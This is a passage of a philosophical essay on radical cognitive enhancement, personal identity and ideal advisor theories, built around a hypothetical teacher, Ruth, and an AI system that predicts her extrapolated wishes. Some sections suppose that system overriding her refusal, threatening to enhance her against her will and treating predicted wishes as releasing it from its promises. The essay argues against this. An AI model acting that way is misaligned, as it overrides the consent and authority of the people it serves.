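Davies concludes that the conservative bias gives many people a reason to avoid radical cognitive enhancement, but that large enough benefits could outweigh that reason. Agar objects only to very powerful enhancements, which are also the ones likely to bring the largest benefits. So even if Ruth's reason is good, someone less attached to their present life could understand it fully and still choose enhancement.

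### Becoming posthuman without becoming someone else

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defends the opposite conclusion. He calls someone posthuman if her healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a current human being could reach without new technology. He claims that for most people there is some posthuman way of living that it could be good for them to adopt, but not that every posthuman life would be good.

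Bostrom begins with the possible objection that Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, wouldn't necessarily benefit from turning into the composer Joseph Haydn, even if Haydn had a better life. Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, and might cease to exist. Bostrom answers that a person could become posthuman and gain new abilities while keeping her memories, her goals and much of her personality.

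He thinks the case for survival is strongest if the process meets seven conditions: it adds to or improves the person's capacities without sacrificing old ones; it is gradual; she freely and competently chooses each step; she can still use her old capacities from time to time; she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires; she keeps many of her relationships; and the change fits her own story of her life. He adds that the process could fall short of some of these and still preserve enough. He also says we shouldn't hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

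Agar could accept nearly all of this, since Bostrom shows that enhancement might leave a person's desires and relationships intact, and Agar says only that there is a serious risk it won't. But Agar thinks radical cognitive enhancement would probably break the condition about basic desires, and listing that condition doesn't make it easier to meet. Still, Ruth can use the list to decide what to ask the clinic. For instance, an afternoon's procedure isn't gradual, and she can't tell from "you could still read novels if you wanted to" whether she would want to.

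Bostrom is more persuasive about long life. The philosopher Walter Glannon had argued that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and intentions couldn't keep someone the same person for that long. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects lasting several centuries, and that better memory would solve the problem of forgetting. He also compares a patient who learns that she will live for a thousand years to a prisoner on death row whose pardon extends his life expectancy from one day to forty years. The pardon multiplies the prisoner's life expectancy by 14,610, and the news may stun him, but he remains the same person.

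Bostrom comes close to Ruth's side when he discusses commitments. Suppose Mr Bloggs is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her central preferences, and she badly wants him to stay human. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if he understood more and lived longer. In a footnote, Bostrom extends this to commitments people make to themselves. If Bloggs has "a firm and well-considered desire not to become posthuman", that could perhaps make the change bad for him.

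Ruth's desire is firm and, by ordinary standards, well considered. But the AI system predicts that she would give it up if she considered it for much longer. Bostrom doesn't say in the footnote how much consideration is enough. If an adult's careful decision qualifies, then Bostrom, one of the best-known advocates of becoming posthuman, has given Ruth a reason to refuse. But hardly anyone has ever had a well-considered desire if the standard is fifty simulated years.

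### Slow change

Agar's examples mostly involve abrupt changes. Danaher (2014), in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, asks why the transition couldn't be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Such a chain would preserve what Parfit calls continuity, even though Ruth would end up very different, as every zygote does when it becomes an adult.

Agar replies that dementia is often gradual too. Sudden dementia would be more frightening, but anyone who wants to avoid dementia would still want to avoid it after learning that it will take ten years. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that slowness alone makes a change acceptable. But it doesn't show that slow enhancement would be bad, because dementia only removes abilities, while the clinic's patients would gain a great deal.

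Davies has an example without that weakness. A young couple, deeply in love, go into politics. Over the years they gradually drift apart, until their marriage is just a convenient display of family stability for the voters. Both of them approve of the result and look back on their early love as naive. Davies thinks they would still have had strong reasons to resist the change if they had seen it coming. Ruth can likewise object to where a change leads, even if the change is gradual.

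Yet the pace of the change may affect where it leads. In his 2010 book, *Humanity's End*, Agar wrote with some approval of more gradual change that would let people still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens. Davies suggests that this might work partly because partners can influence each other's development if it happens slowly enough. Ruth's husband could tell her in the second year that she had become hard to live with, and she might still care enough to listen.

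A gradual process also needs a stopping point. Agar worries that if enhancement is prudent once, it will be prudent again, and that people will never settle into stable values. Davies imagines an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Someone who always went on to the next stretch would never sit down, but most people would eventually pick a spot. Their choice would be rather arbitrary, which Davies thinks is fine. Some people could reasonably sit down where they came in, as Ruth wants to do. But stopping would be harder if the wish to keep going grew stronger with every mile, and Agar fears that enhancement would have that effect.

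Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes spreading radical enhancement over generations. Each generation would receive a moderate enhancement, live with it until it became normal, and then decide whether to go further. After enough generations, people would have abilities that seem radical to us but ordinary to them. Brennan accepts Agar's case against radically enhancing adults who have had no enhancement before, and wants people to reach the same abilities without doing that to anyone.

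Each new baby would need all the earlier enhancements plus the latest one, which together amount to a radical change. Brennan addresses this problem with three restrictions. Any new enhancement must have only a moderate effect compared with the person's own baseline, doctors would measure that baseline at the age of two or later, and some enhancements would have to come before birth or in early childhood. A two-year-old has only a rudimentary identity, and most people remember nothing from before their third birthday, so Brennan thinks there is little for the changes to disrupt.

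This might protect the people of the future, but it can't give a 45-year-old a radically enhanced mind. Ruth would get only a moderate improvement, though her great-grandchildren might be remarkable. Brennan makes an exception for people who have fallen far behind an already enhanced society and want to catch up. After a full assessment and proper consent, they could choose to "psychologically euthanise" themselves.

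Danaher had suggested a faster way to spare adults, by making genetic changes so that children are born posthuman. Agar agrees that such children wouldn't lose an earlier outlook, but thinks parents may still prefer human children who won't look down on them as primitive. He does say "go for it" if posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse. Brennan admits that distant descendants might care roughly as little about us as we do about *Homo erectus*, but hopes people could come to accept this for the sake of progress. Neither method turns Ruth into someone else, so both leave Ruth's own values unchanged.

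### When the alternative is death

Danaher's most serious objection is that Agar compares enhancement with a healthy adult life that carries on, even though real lives end. If radical enhancement were someone's only way to avoid dying, even a small chance of surviving the procedure might make it the rational choice. Agar can't reply that the procedure would be as bad as death, because he claims only that it might be.

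He concedes the point in his letter, where he says it makes sense to jump out of a runaway car heading for a cliff, even though the jump may kill you. But he thinks people can still reasonably prefer to survive as moderately enhanced versions of themselves if that is possible. Ruth's refusal could therefore be prudent at 45 and much less so at 85, even if her values don't change.

She might also ask whether she could have the long life without the faster mind. Agar says in the letter that "this particular argument offers no grounds for rejecting radical life extension". That looks like a concession, since the chapter on identity has a section headed "A Threat to Identity from Life Extension". But he may mean only that his argument about present values doesn't apply to life extension.

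Davies agrees that the two enhancements differ. In *Humanity's End*, Agar predicted that people who stopped ageing would have so many more years to lose that they would become terrified of accidents and give up even trips to the cinema. Davies doubts that people calculate risks so carefully. Even if they did, someone who had stopped ageing would still love her partner and want to go out with him, which would give her a motive to overcome the fear. Radical cognitive enhancement could remove that love, and therefore the motive.

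Agar doesn't seem to have abandoned the argument since then. The contents list of his *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2023) includes a chapter on radical and moderate cognitive enhancement and another on radical life extension. But the book is a set of conversations whose characters' views range from blanket rejection to ecstatic endorsement, so none of them necessarily speaks for him. On his website, he mentions the "expected disappointments" of radical life extension, which suggests he remains unconvinced by at least some of its promises.

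### A successor who never arrives

Agar's claims about risk all concern a successor who will actually live. The extrapolated self may exist only as a prediction, and Ruth doesn't lose her husband or her novels by hearing what that self would want.

Agar's work on memory still raises a question about the extrapolated self's judgment. If people need their old interests to reconstruct what an experience was like, a self who has outgrown Ruth's interests may know every fact about the classroom but have a poor sense of what it was like to love being there. Whether the AI's version of Ruth has this problem depends on how the system built her, and a version that kept her old interests might not want the procedure at all.

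## When one stage of a life has authority over another

People lose much of what they once cared about when they grow up, and most are glad it happened. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use this to argue for enhancement, as Danaher describes in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*. As a child, Ruth wanted to climb trees and read comics, and she would have found her present evenings of marking and novels unbearable. If it was good for her to outgrow that life, it might also be good for her to outgrow this one through enhancement. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who welcome growing up but resist enhancement are often biased in favour of the way things are.

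The comparison also threatens Ruth's right to refuse. Parents overrule children partly on behalf of the adults they will become. If Ruth is like a child compared with her enhanced successor, somebody might feel entitled to overrule her too.

### No higher authority

Agar thinks the comparison fails, partly because the gap is much wider. Children build up skills slowly, through practice, whereas an implant could replace the parts of Ruth's brain that do mathematics and make her brilliant at it with no effort on her part. In his main reply, he defines adulthood by its role in a life, because he thinks defining it by the traits of human adults would be speciesist. On his definition, adulthood is the stage at which a being has the resources to reach "final and decisive plans" about its life, and nobody has higher authority over its basic values. Childhood prepares for this stage, and a child's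 wish about the direction of her life lacks authority simply because she is a child.

In his letter to Danaher, Agar describes eight-year-olds who want to get married or join the army. Responsible parents refuse, however persuasive the children are, because the adults they become will be better informed and might well reject the choice. Ruth is already an adult by Agar's definition. An enhanced successor might be an adult of another kind, but Ruth isn't preparing to become her.

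Agar treats people who are going to be cognitively enhanced differently from those who are not. Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom has booked the procedure for August and is deciding in June whether to sign a thirty-year mortgage. On Agar's view, Tom is like a child who expects to grow up, and whether his choice is good or bad depends on the information his enhanced self will have. Ruth has no booking, so she can reject the authority of what Agar calls "some putative cognitively enhanced judge" who finds her marriage and her Jane Austen novels worthless.

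In ordinary planning, if Ruth will need a pension at 70, she has a reason to save at 45, but she has no reason to save for a yacht she will never want. Parfit argued that the reasons people will have later carry authority now, and that this is a problem for anyone who thinks all reasons come from desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that later reasons sometimes carry authority now. Tom should allow for his successor's reasons because they will be different from his own, while Ruth's successor won't have different reasons unless Ruth changes her mind.

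Agar thinks Tom is in an unhappy position. A child's parents know roughly what adults value and can stop her committing herself too early. Tom has no posthuman parents, so he can't tell which of his present projects his successor will care about, and Agar expects this doubt to gradually undermine all of them. Danaher finds this point weak, because there will be somebody to ask as soon as one person has had the procedure. That person could tell Tom what he is likely to value in September, but would be less use to Ruth, who wants to know whether to become someone with those values at all.

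### A decision that creates its own authority

Agar's condition has a problem if someone else decides who will be enhanced. Suppose the AI system controls the clinic. On Sunday, Ruth doesn't expect the procedure, so her successor has no authority over her. On Monday, the system announces that it will enhance her on Friday whether she agrees or not. Ruth believes it, so she now expects the procedure. If expecting the procedure is enough to give her successor authority, then a successor who will be delighted with the enhancement has authority over Ruth's refusal, and the system has created the authority it needed just by making a credible threat.

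Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses a rule that comes close to identifying what has gone wrong here. Under this rule, you can't justify an act by a fact that depends on your doing it. Harman objects that the rule wouldn't exclude some bad arguments. As worded, it also seems to exclude good ones, since relief from toothache depends on going to the dentist and is an excellent reason to go. But a benefit of an act is different from permission to do it. A dentist can cite the relief that treatment will bring, but can't claim that a patient's later gratitude will supply the consent she is withholding now.

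Agar could repair his condition by saying that an enhanced self has authority only over people who have freely chosen to become enhanced. Tom's successor would still have authority over him, but Ruth's would have none over her, even on Thursday night. This seems right for adults but doesn't work for children, who never choose to grow up.

Agar says that children could escape the authority of their adult selves by resolving not to grow up, though most children want to grow up. A pill that kept an eight-year-old eight for ever would make this possible. Suppose a girl who loves her toys resolves to take it. If her resolution counts, no adult self has authority over her. But her resolution is a child's wish about the direction of her life, and by Agar's definition such wishes have no authority. Most parents would lock the pills away, and they would be right to, because the girl can't yet judge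 what she would be giving up. Her expectations about growing up have little to do with why they would be right.

### Capacity as a threshold or a scale

That brings Agar's argument back to capacities, which are also the focus of Danaher's criticism. Danaher says Agar comes close to "definitionally stacking the deck" against enhancement. If adulthood is by definition a stage with no higher authority, and human beings reach it at about eighteen, then no later stage can overrule it. Danaher also can't tell whether the definition depends on what adults can do or only on the authority it gives them.

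Agar answers that the authority follows from the capacities. Normal human adults have the capacity to make good decisions about the direction of their lives, and they keep both the capacity and the authority even when they decide badly. This helps Ruth, because she could have the authority to refuse even if refusing were a mistake.

The answer removes the appearance of a trick, but it leaves open whether authority depends on reaching a threshold of the capacity or on having more of it than someone else. If there is a threshold, Ruth passed it long ago, and greater intelligence gives nobody a right to overrule her. If the comparison matters, her successor would have more of the capacity than she does. Agar needs the threshold, but he justifies parents overruling children by saying that the adult self is better informed, which is a comparison. A successor who thought a thousand times faster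 than Ruth would also be better informed than she is.

The way adults treat one another supports the threshold. A brilliant surgeon may know much more than her patient about nearly everything, but she doesn't get to decide whom the patient marries. Similarly, Ruth will probably think more slowly at 80 than she does at 45, but people don't conclude from this that her wishes at 45 should govern her retirement.

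Ruth can form a stable view of what a life is for and understand what a marriage would commit her to. An eight-year-old can't yet do either, and this matters more than her lack of speed. That is a reason to doubt an enthusiast's claim that the differences above are small, and that the gap between Ruth and her successor would be more like the gap between the child and Ruth. Like the child, Ruth can't properly imagine the life she is turning down. That gives her a reason to listen to anyone who can describe it, but it would be odd to say that people lack authority over a choice whenever one of the options is unfamiliar, since they would then have no authority to refuse to emigrate to a country they didn't know.

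Treating capacity as a scale also leads to a regress. If people never stop enhancing themselves, as Agar fears, each stage of life will be only a childhood that prepares for the next. His example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's goal of saturating the cosmos with our intelligence. Danaher observes that this project would eventually end if the cosmos is finite, but that does little to ease the worry.

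If the more capable self always has authority, the regress is a problem for Ruth's opponents too. Her successor's approval would have only the standing of a child's, because some later, more capable being could confirm or cancel it. The same would be true of the extrapolated self's wish. If fifty years of simulated reflection outrank Ruth's own, five hundred years would outrank those fifty, and the AI system would have no particular reason to stop and report to her when it did.

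Danaher doubts that any period of a person's life normally has authority over another. He allows an exception for someone whose illness has destroyed her ability to make decisions, because we should then probably look back to a time when she had it.

### Infants who might not want to grow up

Yudkowsky argues against an AI that simply gives each individual her own extrapolated wish, on the grounds that babies don't want to be adults, even if most children do. The idea that infants are destined to become human adults comes from their genes and their parents, not from anything in the mind of a six-month-old. An AI that added knowledge and power to that mind, and nothing else from outside it, might produce a sort of super-infant with no interest in becoming an adult. He also worries that people with Alzheimer's disease might lack the mental complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue.

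To Yudkowsky, diverting infants from becoming human in the name of individual rights looks like following philosophy "off a cliff". But he isn't certain. He imagines a civilization of the thirty-second century that is used to much stranger minds and asks what is wrong with letting the infants go their own way. Alternatively, humankind might agree on a range of acceptable starting points and require every mind outside it to grow until it was inside. A six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. (He treats it as a separate question whether an adult could choose to become six again.)

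An adult's authority over her infant self can't rest on anything the infant wanted or expected. If a baby's extrapolated wishes depend entirely on what someone adds to her, following those wishes isn't deferring to her. Other people have to choose a direction for her development, and they choose the one that leads to someone who can choose for herself. Once she can, they no longer have that reason to choose on her behalf.

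Yudkowsky's minimum works in much the same way, and Ruth is well above it if it is set at the level of an ordinary eighteen-year-old. But he would leave the minimum to humankind's extrapolated volition, which might set it elsewhere. His examples of things a good future might contain that would horrify people today include everyone being uploaded "whether they like it or not". He uses this to illustrate culture shock and doesn't recommend it. But if extrapolated humanity did decide that minds like Ruth's were unfinished, the only protection in his scheme would be a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who might look at the predicted outcome beforehand and answer yes or no.

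### Instructions from an earlier self

Danaher's exception for illness covers the dementia patient who once left instructions not to prolong her life and now enjoys gardening. Ronald Dworkin, unlike Dresser, thought her instructions should be followed, because when she wrote them she could still judge what would make her life as a whole good.

The loss of connections can destroy the authority of the patient's instructions or leave it intact, depending on whether she is still a person. Animalists will say that she is the same individual even if no connections are left. On Parfit's view, a person can gradually cease to exist before her heart stops, as the distinctive features of her mental life disappear. His clearest case is an incurable coma, in which the human being is still alive but the person is gone. The gardener isn't in a coma, and she plainly still has a mental life. If she is a new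 person, as Dresser's argument implies, the instructions have no more authority over her treatment than a neighbour's. If she is no longer a person at all, the property-like right that Buchanan and Brock proposed may let the earlier woman's wishes govern.

Dworkin's reason for letting an intelligent woman overrule the patient she becomes is that the patient has lost an ability. Ruth hasn't lost anything; she only has less ability than a more intelligent Ruth would have. Her opponents might try to use this case to argue that the more intelligent Ruth may overrule the actual one, but Dworkin's reason doesn't apply to her.

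Parfit describes a harder case, in which both selves are of sound mind. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

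Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. If you promise never to give a friend cigarettes, you can ignore his begging, but only because addiction clouds his judgment. The middle-aged Russian, however, is thinking clearly. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes that, in some sense, the man asking isn't the man she promised. Parfit finds this belief natural. She loves the young man she married, and she would feel she was betraying him if she broke her promise.

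*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) objects that the case is more complicated than Parfit recognizes, and that living in his world might be much harder than he allows. The marriage would be difficult because the wife would be loyal to the person her husband used to be.

Weak connectedness may stop the young man's later self from cancelling the promise, but it doesn't give the young man authority over that later self. Parfit notes that a promise can easily cover the later selves of the person who receives it ("I'll help you, and whoever you become"). It is much less clear that someone can promise on behalf of his own later selves, because people can commit only themselves. Parfit also finds it plausible that commitments weaken as connectedness does. If the middle-aged landowner is like another person, then the young socialist has arranged to give away somebody else's inheritance, and a claim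 that the peasants deserve it would be a separate argument for doing so.

The young man may also have been wrong about which of his selves was the corrupt one. Yudkowsky, discussing whether the past should have a veto over the future, points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An earlier self's horror is poor evidence that a later self has become corrupt. Ruth's dismay at a successor who finds novels tedious could be a prejudice of this kind.

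Ruth, however, is only asking others to respect a decision she is making now about the present, which requires no authority over a later self. She could try to bind a later self, as the Russian does, by making her husband promise never to let the clinic have her. But if she calmly changed her mind at 60, most people would think she could release him from the promise, because fifteen years of ordinary life don't usually make someone that different.

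The Russian case also shows that an extrapolated self can't release others from promises made to the actual person. Suppose the AI system has promised to respect Ruth's decisions. Only Ruth can release it from that promise, and predicting that she would do so after fifty years of thought doesn't release it. If you owe a friend £500 and know that she would cancel the debt if she were wiser and more generous, you still owe her £500. This is true however closely the wiser friend resembles the actual one.

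### Wronging a later self

Parfit also gives an argument that counts against Ruth. He thinks it can be rational to care less about a distant future self, so he can't say that a boy who starts smoking, accepting a painful death in fifty years for small pleasures now, must be irrational. But Parfit is sure that great imprudence deserves criticism, and he suggests calling it morally wrong. The boy feels about the man he will become roughly as he feels about his friends' aged parents. Like future generations, future selves have no vote and can't defend themselves against what people do now, so we shouldn't do to them what it would be wrong to do to other people.

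He sees two ways to fit this into a moral theory. We could say that it is wrong to make things go worse, even if they go worse only for ourselves. Or we could count our future selves among the people to whom we have special obligations, such as our children, pupils and clients.

Either way, the case for interference becomes stronger. Most people think that adults have a right to be foolish, but nobody thinks they have a right to do serious wrong, and Parfit concludes that we ought to prevent great imprudence even if this takes coercion. He grants that the usual objections to paternalism remain as strong as before, namely that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that it is harder for others to know that they are mistakes. An AI system that predicted Ruth very accurately would have an answer to the second objection, at least for mistakes of fact.

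Unlike the boy who smokes, Ruth has no victim, even though she is turning down a possible thousand years of life. A man of sixty will exist whether or not the boy smokes, and his lungs will be either healthy or diseased. Ruth's enhanced successor will exist only if she says yes. If she says no, she takes a thousand years from nobody, just as a couple who decide against children do not wrong the children they never had.

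Ruth at 85 is a more serious candidate. If Ruth refuses, this older self will exist unless Ruth dies first, and she may be ill and frightened and wish she had gone to the clinic. But if Ruth had gone, a posthuman would have existed at that date instead of a retired teacher. If we treat the teacher and the posthuman as different selves, as Parfit does to make it easier to see imprudence as a wrong, then the refusal hasn't made the teacher worse off, because she wouldn't otherwise have existed. If we treat them all as one Ruth, she may have lost something by refusing, but the comparison with harming another person is much weaker.

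On Parfit's other version, an act can be wrong without harming anyone. If it is wrong to make things go worse, Ruth's choice might be wrong simply because the world would be better with the successor in it. But that is a reason to create excellent lives in general. It would apply equally to a stranger whom the clinic could create from scratch, so it wouldn't show that Ruth had been imprudent.

Her reasons also matter. Parfit denies that autonomy includes a right to inflict great harm on yourself "for no good reason", and his smoker acts for small pleasures. Ruth is protecting her marriage and her work, which are among the main things that make her life worth living. She would be much more like the smoker if the clinic sold a safe injection that prevented the painful diseases of old age without affecting her mind, and she couldn't be bothered to have it. The same retired teacher would then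 exist at 85 with or without the injection, and she could fairly complain that Ruth had skipped it.

Another of Parfit's examples, the Child's Burden, uses the same way of thinking to support Ruth. Adults must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child for the sake of a greater benefit, either to the child himself when he grows up or to someone else, such as his younger brother. Most people think the hardship at least can't be unfair if the benefit goes to the child. Parfit replies that, because the child and the adult have so few connections, we might say that the benefit goes to "only his adult self", and call that unfair too. (He recognizes that utilitarians would instead stop caring who benefits in either case.) If later selves are enough like other people for Ruth to wrong them, then it is also unfair to take away her marriage for their sake.

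### Being glad afterwards

The clinic can still promise that Ruth will be glad. Earlier doubts about such promises came from the suspicion that the procedure itself would produce the gladness. Harman's objection is more general and applies even if the successor is well informed, clear-headed and entirely reasonable.

She starts with reasoning that few would question. She is choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema, realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. Then she considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl would love her child and reasonably be glad she had him, but she should still wait until she is older.

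To find the difference, Harman examines a principle that seems to lie behind both pieces of reasoning, which she calls Reflection for Desires, and concludes that it is false. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer it and that you won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because the truth doesn't change and you can treat your better-informed future self as an expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer does change, because it depends partly on whom you love and what you are like. A mother can reasonably prefer the life that has her son in it, while admitting that waiting would have been wiser, but the fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have a son to love, so she lacks this reason.

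One of her examples is quite close to Ruth's choice. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value these traits and be glad she had joined. She thinks this doesn't show that she should join, although she admits that the reasoning looks better here than in the teenager's case.

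Harman applies the same analysis to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They will love the deaf adult their child becomes and, reasonably, won't wish him otherwise. She thinks they should still choose the implant. Many deaf people would reject her claim that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but her case against the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer refusing the implant. She also denies that choosing the implant insults deaf adults, because you can value people as they are and still choose differently for others. Similarly, Ruth can accept that her successor would be right to be glad, and still refuse to become her.

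Ruth will probably also be glad if she refuses. In fifteen years she may look at her husband and her bookshelves and be relieved that she refused. Harman also rejects the conclusion that neither choice would be a mistake. The fourteen-year-old would be glad if she had the baby and glad if she waited, but having the baby now would still be unreasonable.

Promising more intense gladness doesn't help the clinic's case either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the fifth child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly satisfied with a sensible decision. The stronger feeling comes from love and isn't evidence about which choice was better. Similarly, a posthuman might be more ecstatic about her decision than any 60-year-old teacher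 ever is about anything, but that wouldn't be evidence that she chose well.

Harman thinks future gladness can be a good sign that a choice is right. She will be glad she worked on the paper because working on it was the better choice, so her gladness is a good sign that she should do it. It stops being a good sign if it would be unreasonable or would come from misleading evidence, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. This inability is very likely to affect Ruth's successor. It also affects the pod people in Agar's film example, who keep all their memories but now hold only the aliens' values. But if Ruth refuses, at 60 she will love her husband and be unable to identify with a posthuman, so her expected contentment isn't much of an argument for refusing either.

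The extrapolated self's wish needs separate treatment, because she isn't looking back on a procedure she has had. If the AI system only corrected Ruth's factual beliefs, Harman's objection hardly applies. A preference that changes only because of new facts is rather like an expert's belief, and Ruth should take it seriously. But if the system also gave the simulated Ruth fifty years of new friends and ambitions, she may have come to want the procedure for what are good reasons for her but not for the actual Ruth. So Ruth would need to know whether the simulated Ruth changed her mind because of the facts or because of her new friends and ambitions.

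So far the AI system has predicted only what a greatly altered Ruth would want. A prediction of regret would be harder to dismiss. Harman considers the principle that if someone will reasonably be glad she did something, and would reasonably regret not doing it, then she should do it. None of her examples refutes this, although she suspects that some aversions may make regret reasonable even after the right choice. If the system predicted that Ruth at 80, with no extra intelligence and her marriage intact, would bitterly regret having refused, Ruth would have a much better reason to reconsider.

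## Whether an idealized self's advice binds the actual one

A prediction of regret would give Ruth evidence, which she could weigh against everything else she knows. But ideal advisor theorists hold that what a well-informed version of Ruth would want for her determines what is good for her, so she has nothing to weigh it against. Peter Railton's version, one of the best known, distinguishes what the ideal self wants for herself from what she wants for the actual person.

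### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a tourist who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make him feel worse, and water or clear soda would make him feel better. As the blog series *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) points out, these facts hold whatever Lonnie believes or wants, and he can learn them from experience. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all about his body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink water, so water is good for Lonnie even while he asks for milk.

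What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself could be quite different. Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and have no desire to look. Murphy (1999) quotes a definition from another of Railton's 1986 papers that avoids this problem. Under that definition, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. Of the philosophers Murphy compares, only Railton uses desires about desires.

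The AI system predicts that Ruth would want the procedure if she knew more and reflected for longer. This could mean that the extrapolated Ruth would want it for herself or that she would want it for the actual Ruth. After fifty years of simulated thought, she may have run out of novels and want a larger mind for herself. But she may hope that the actual Ruth, who is 45, loves her husband and has a class halfway through *Macbeth*, stays as she is. Similarly, a retired man who wants to spend every day fishing can be glad that he didn't want to at forty. On Railton's account, only the wish for the actual Ruth bears on her good, so she should ask the system which wish it predicted.

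It is also unclear why the extrapolated Ruth would want anything for the actual one. Lonnie-Plus presumably cares about Lonnie because he is Lonnie with some extra facts. But Parfit argued that it isn't irrational to care less about a later self with whom one has few connections, and the same should hold for the later self's concern for the earlier one. A well-informed self who shared a tenth of Ruth's features might take little interest in her without getting any facts wrong. Railton therefore needs a strong psychological tie between the two, or some other source of concern, to ensure that the advisor is trying to help.

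### Why Ruth should care

Railton discusses Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks this may be perfectly rational, because a person's reasons depend on his ends and justice doesn't serve the knave's. But a person isn't supposed to be able to reasonably dismiss his own good in this way. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Railton wants an account of a person's good that isn't "intolerably alienating". If Ruth could accept that her advisor wants the procedure for her and still reasonably ask the knave's question, the account would fail by Railton's own standard.

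Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that a person could be unmoved by the advice of an idealized, fully informed version of herself. Norlin (1995) sets out the argument in a review. On Rosati's view, something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about under ordinary good conditions, when she isn't distressed and knows the available information. But her idealized advisor must fully comprehend her options, which takes imagination and feeling as well as facts. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathize with them to grasp how much this upsets them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not be moved by what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

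Ruth is calm and well informed, so she seems to meet Rosati's ordinary conditions. Her advisor's extra capacities are largely intellectual. If the advisor wants Ruth to have the procedure because proofs that no present human could follow are beautiful, Ruth can fully believe that they are and still not care.

Rosati's objection can apply even if the advisor is the same person as the one being advised. The tactless woman might develop empathy at fifty, and on almost any theory of identity she would be the same woman. But at forty she might still have no interest in what her later self would want. So Ruth could accept that the advisor is Ruth and still raise the objection.

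The objection is weaker if the advisor can appeal to something the person already cares about. The tactless woman may not mind hurting people, but she may well mind that nobody invites her to dinner. Ruth would listen closely to an advisor who told her that a faster mind would let her cure her husband's heart disease. Much depends on how broadly we describe what Ruth cares about. The proofs are irrelevant if she cares about novels, but if she loves novels because she loves understanding things, the advisor can claim to offer her more of what she loves. Ruth would probably insist on deciding for herself which description is right.

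Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether people would care what their advisors wanted for them. He also points out that Rosati's target is full information, meaning everything there is to know about a person's options. He thinks Rosati might accept an account limited to what the person herself is capable of knowing. For Ruth, this limit would exclude reasons that only a much faster mind could follow, but include any that a patient friend could teach her in a few years.

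Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related complaint from Rosati, who says that full information theorists identify a person with her current motivational system, roughly the desires that now move her, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. People often have ideals that conflict with those desires. Beaulieu replies that we can treat the ideals as part of the motivational system. A lazy man who admires energetic people would then have an advisor who considered both his admiration and his laziness. This seems right, but it doesn't favour either side in the clinic case. A teacher's ideal might be to know everything, which would support the procedure, or to be good at the life she has, which would give her a further reason to refuse.

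Beaulieu also argues that the changes someone must undergo to become fully informed are beneficial, so they don't take away the authority of her informed judgments. That is easy to believe about the tactless woman's empathy but much harder to believe about losing the enjoyment of novels. Calling such a change a benefit requires a standard. If the standard is what Ruth's fully informed self would want, we are relying on the self that the changes produced. If it is anything else, that other standard determines what is good for Ruth, and consulting the advisor is only a way to find out about it.

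### An advisor who could love any life

Rosati also doubts that the idea of an ideal advisor is coherent. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is simple, because eating either one leaves your tastes as they were. But the life someone leads helps to form her tastes. Norlin's review gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

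Ruth's options are even further apart. An hour's lesson would seem to last nearly six weeks at a thousand times her present speed. An advisor would have to find that lesson absorbing to appreciate Ruth's present life fully, but might have to find it almost unendurable to appreciate the enhanced life as well. If the advisor could switch between these reactions at will, it is hard to see which should guide her advice.

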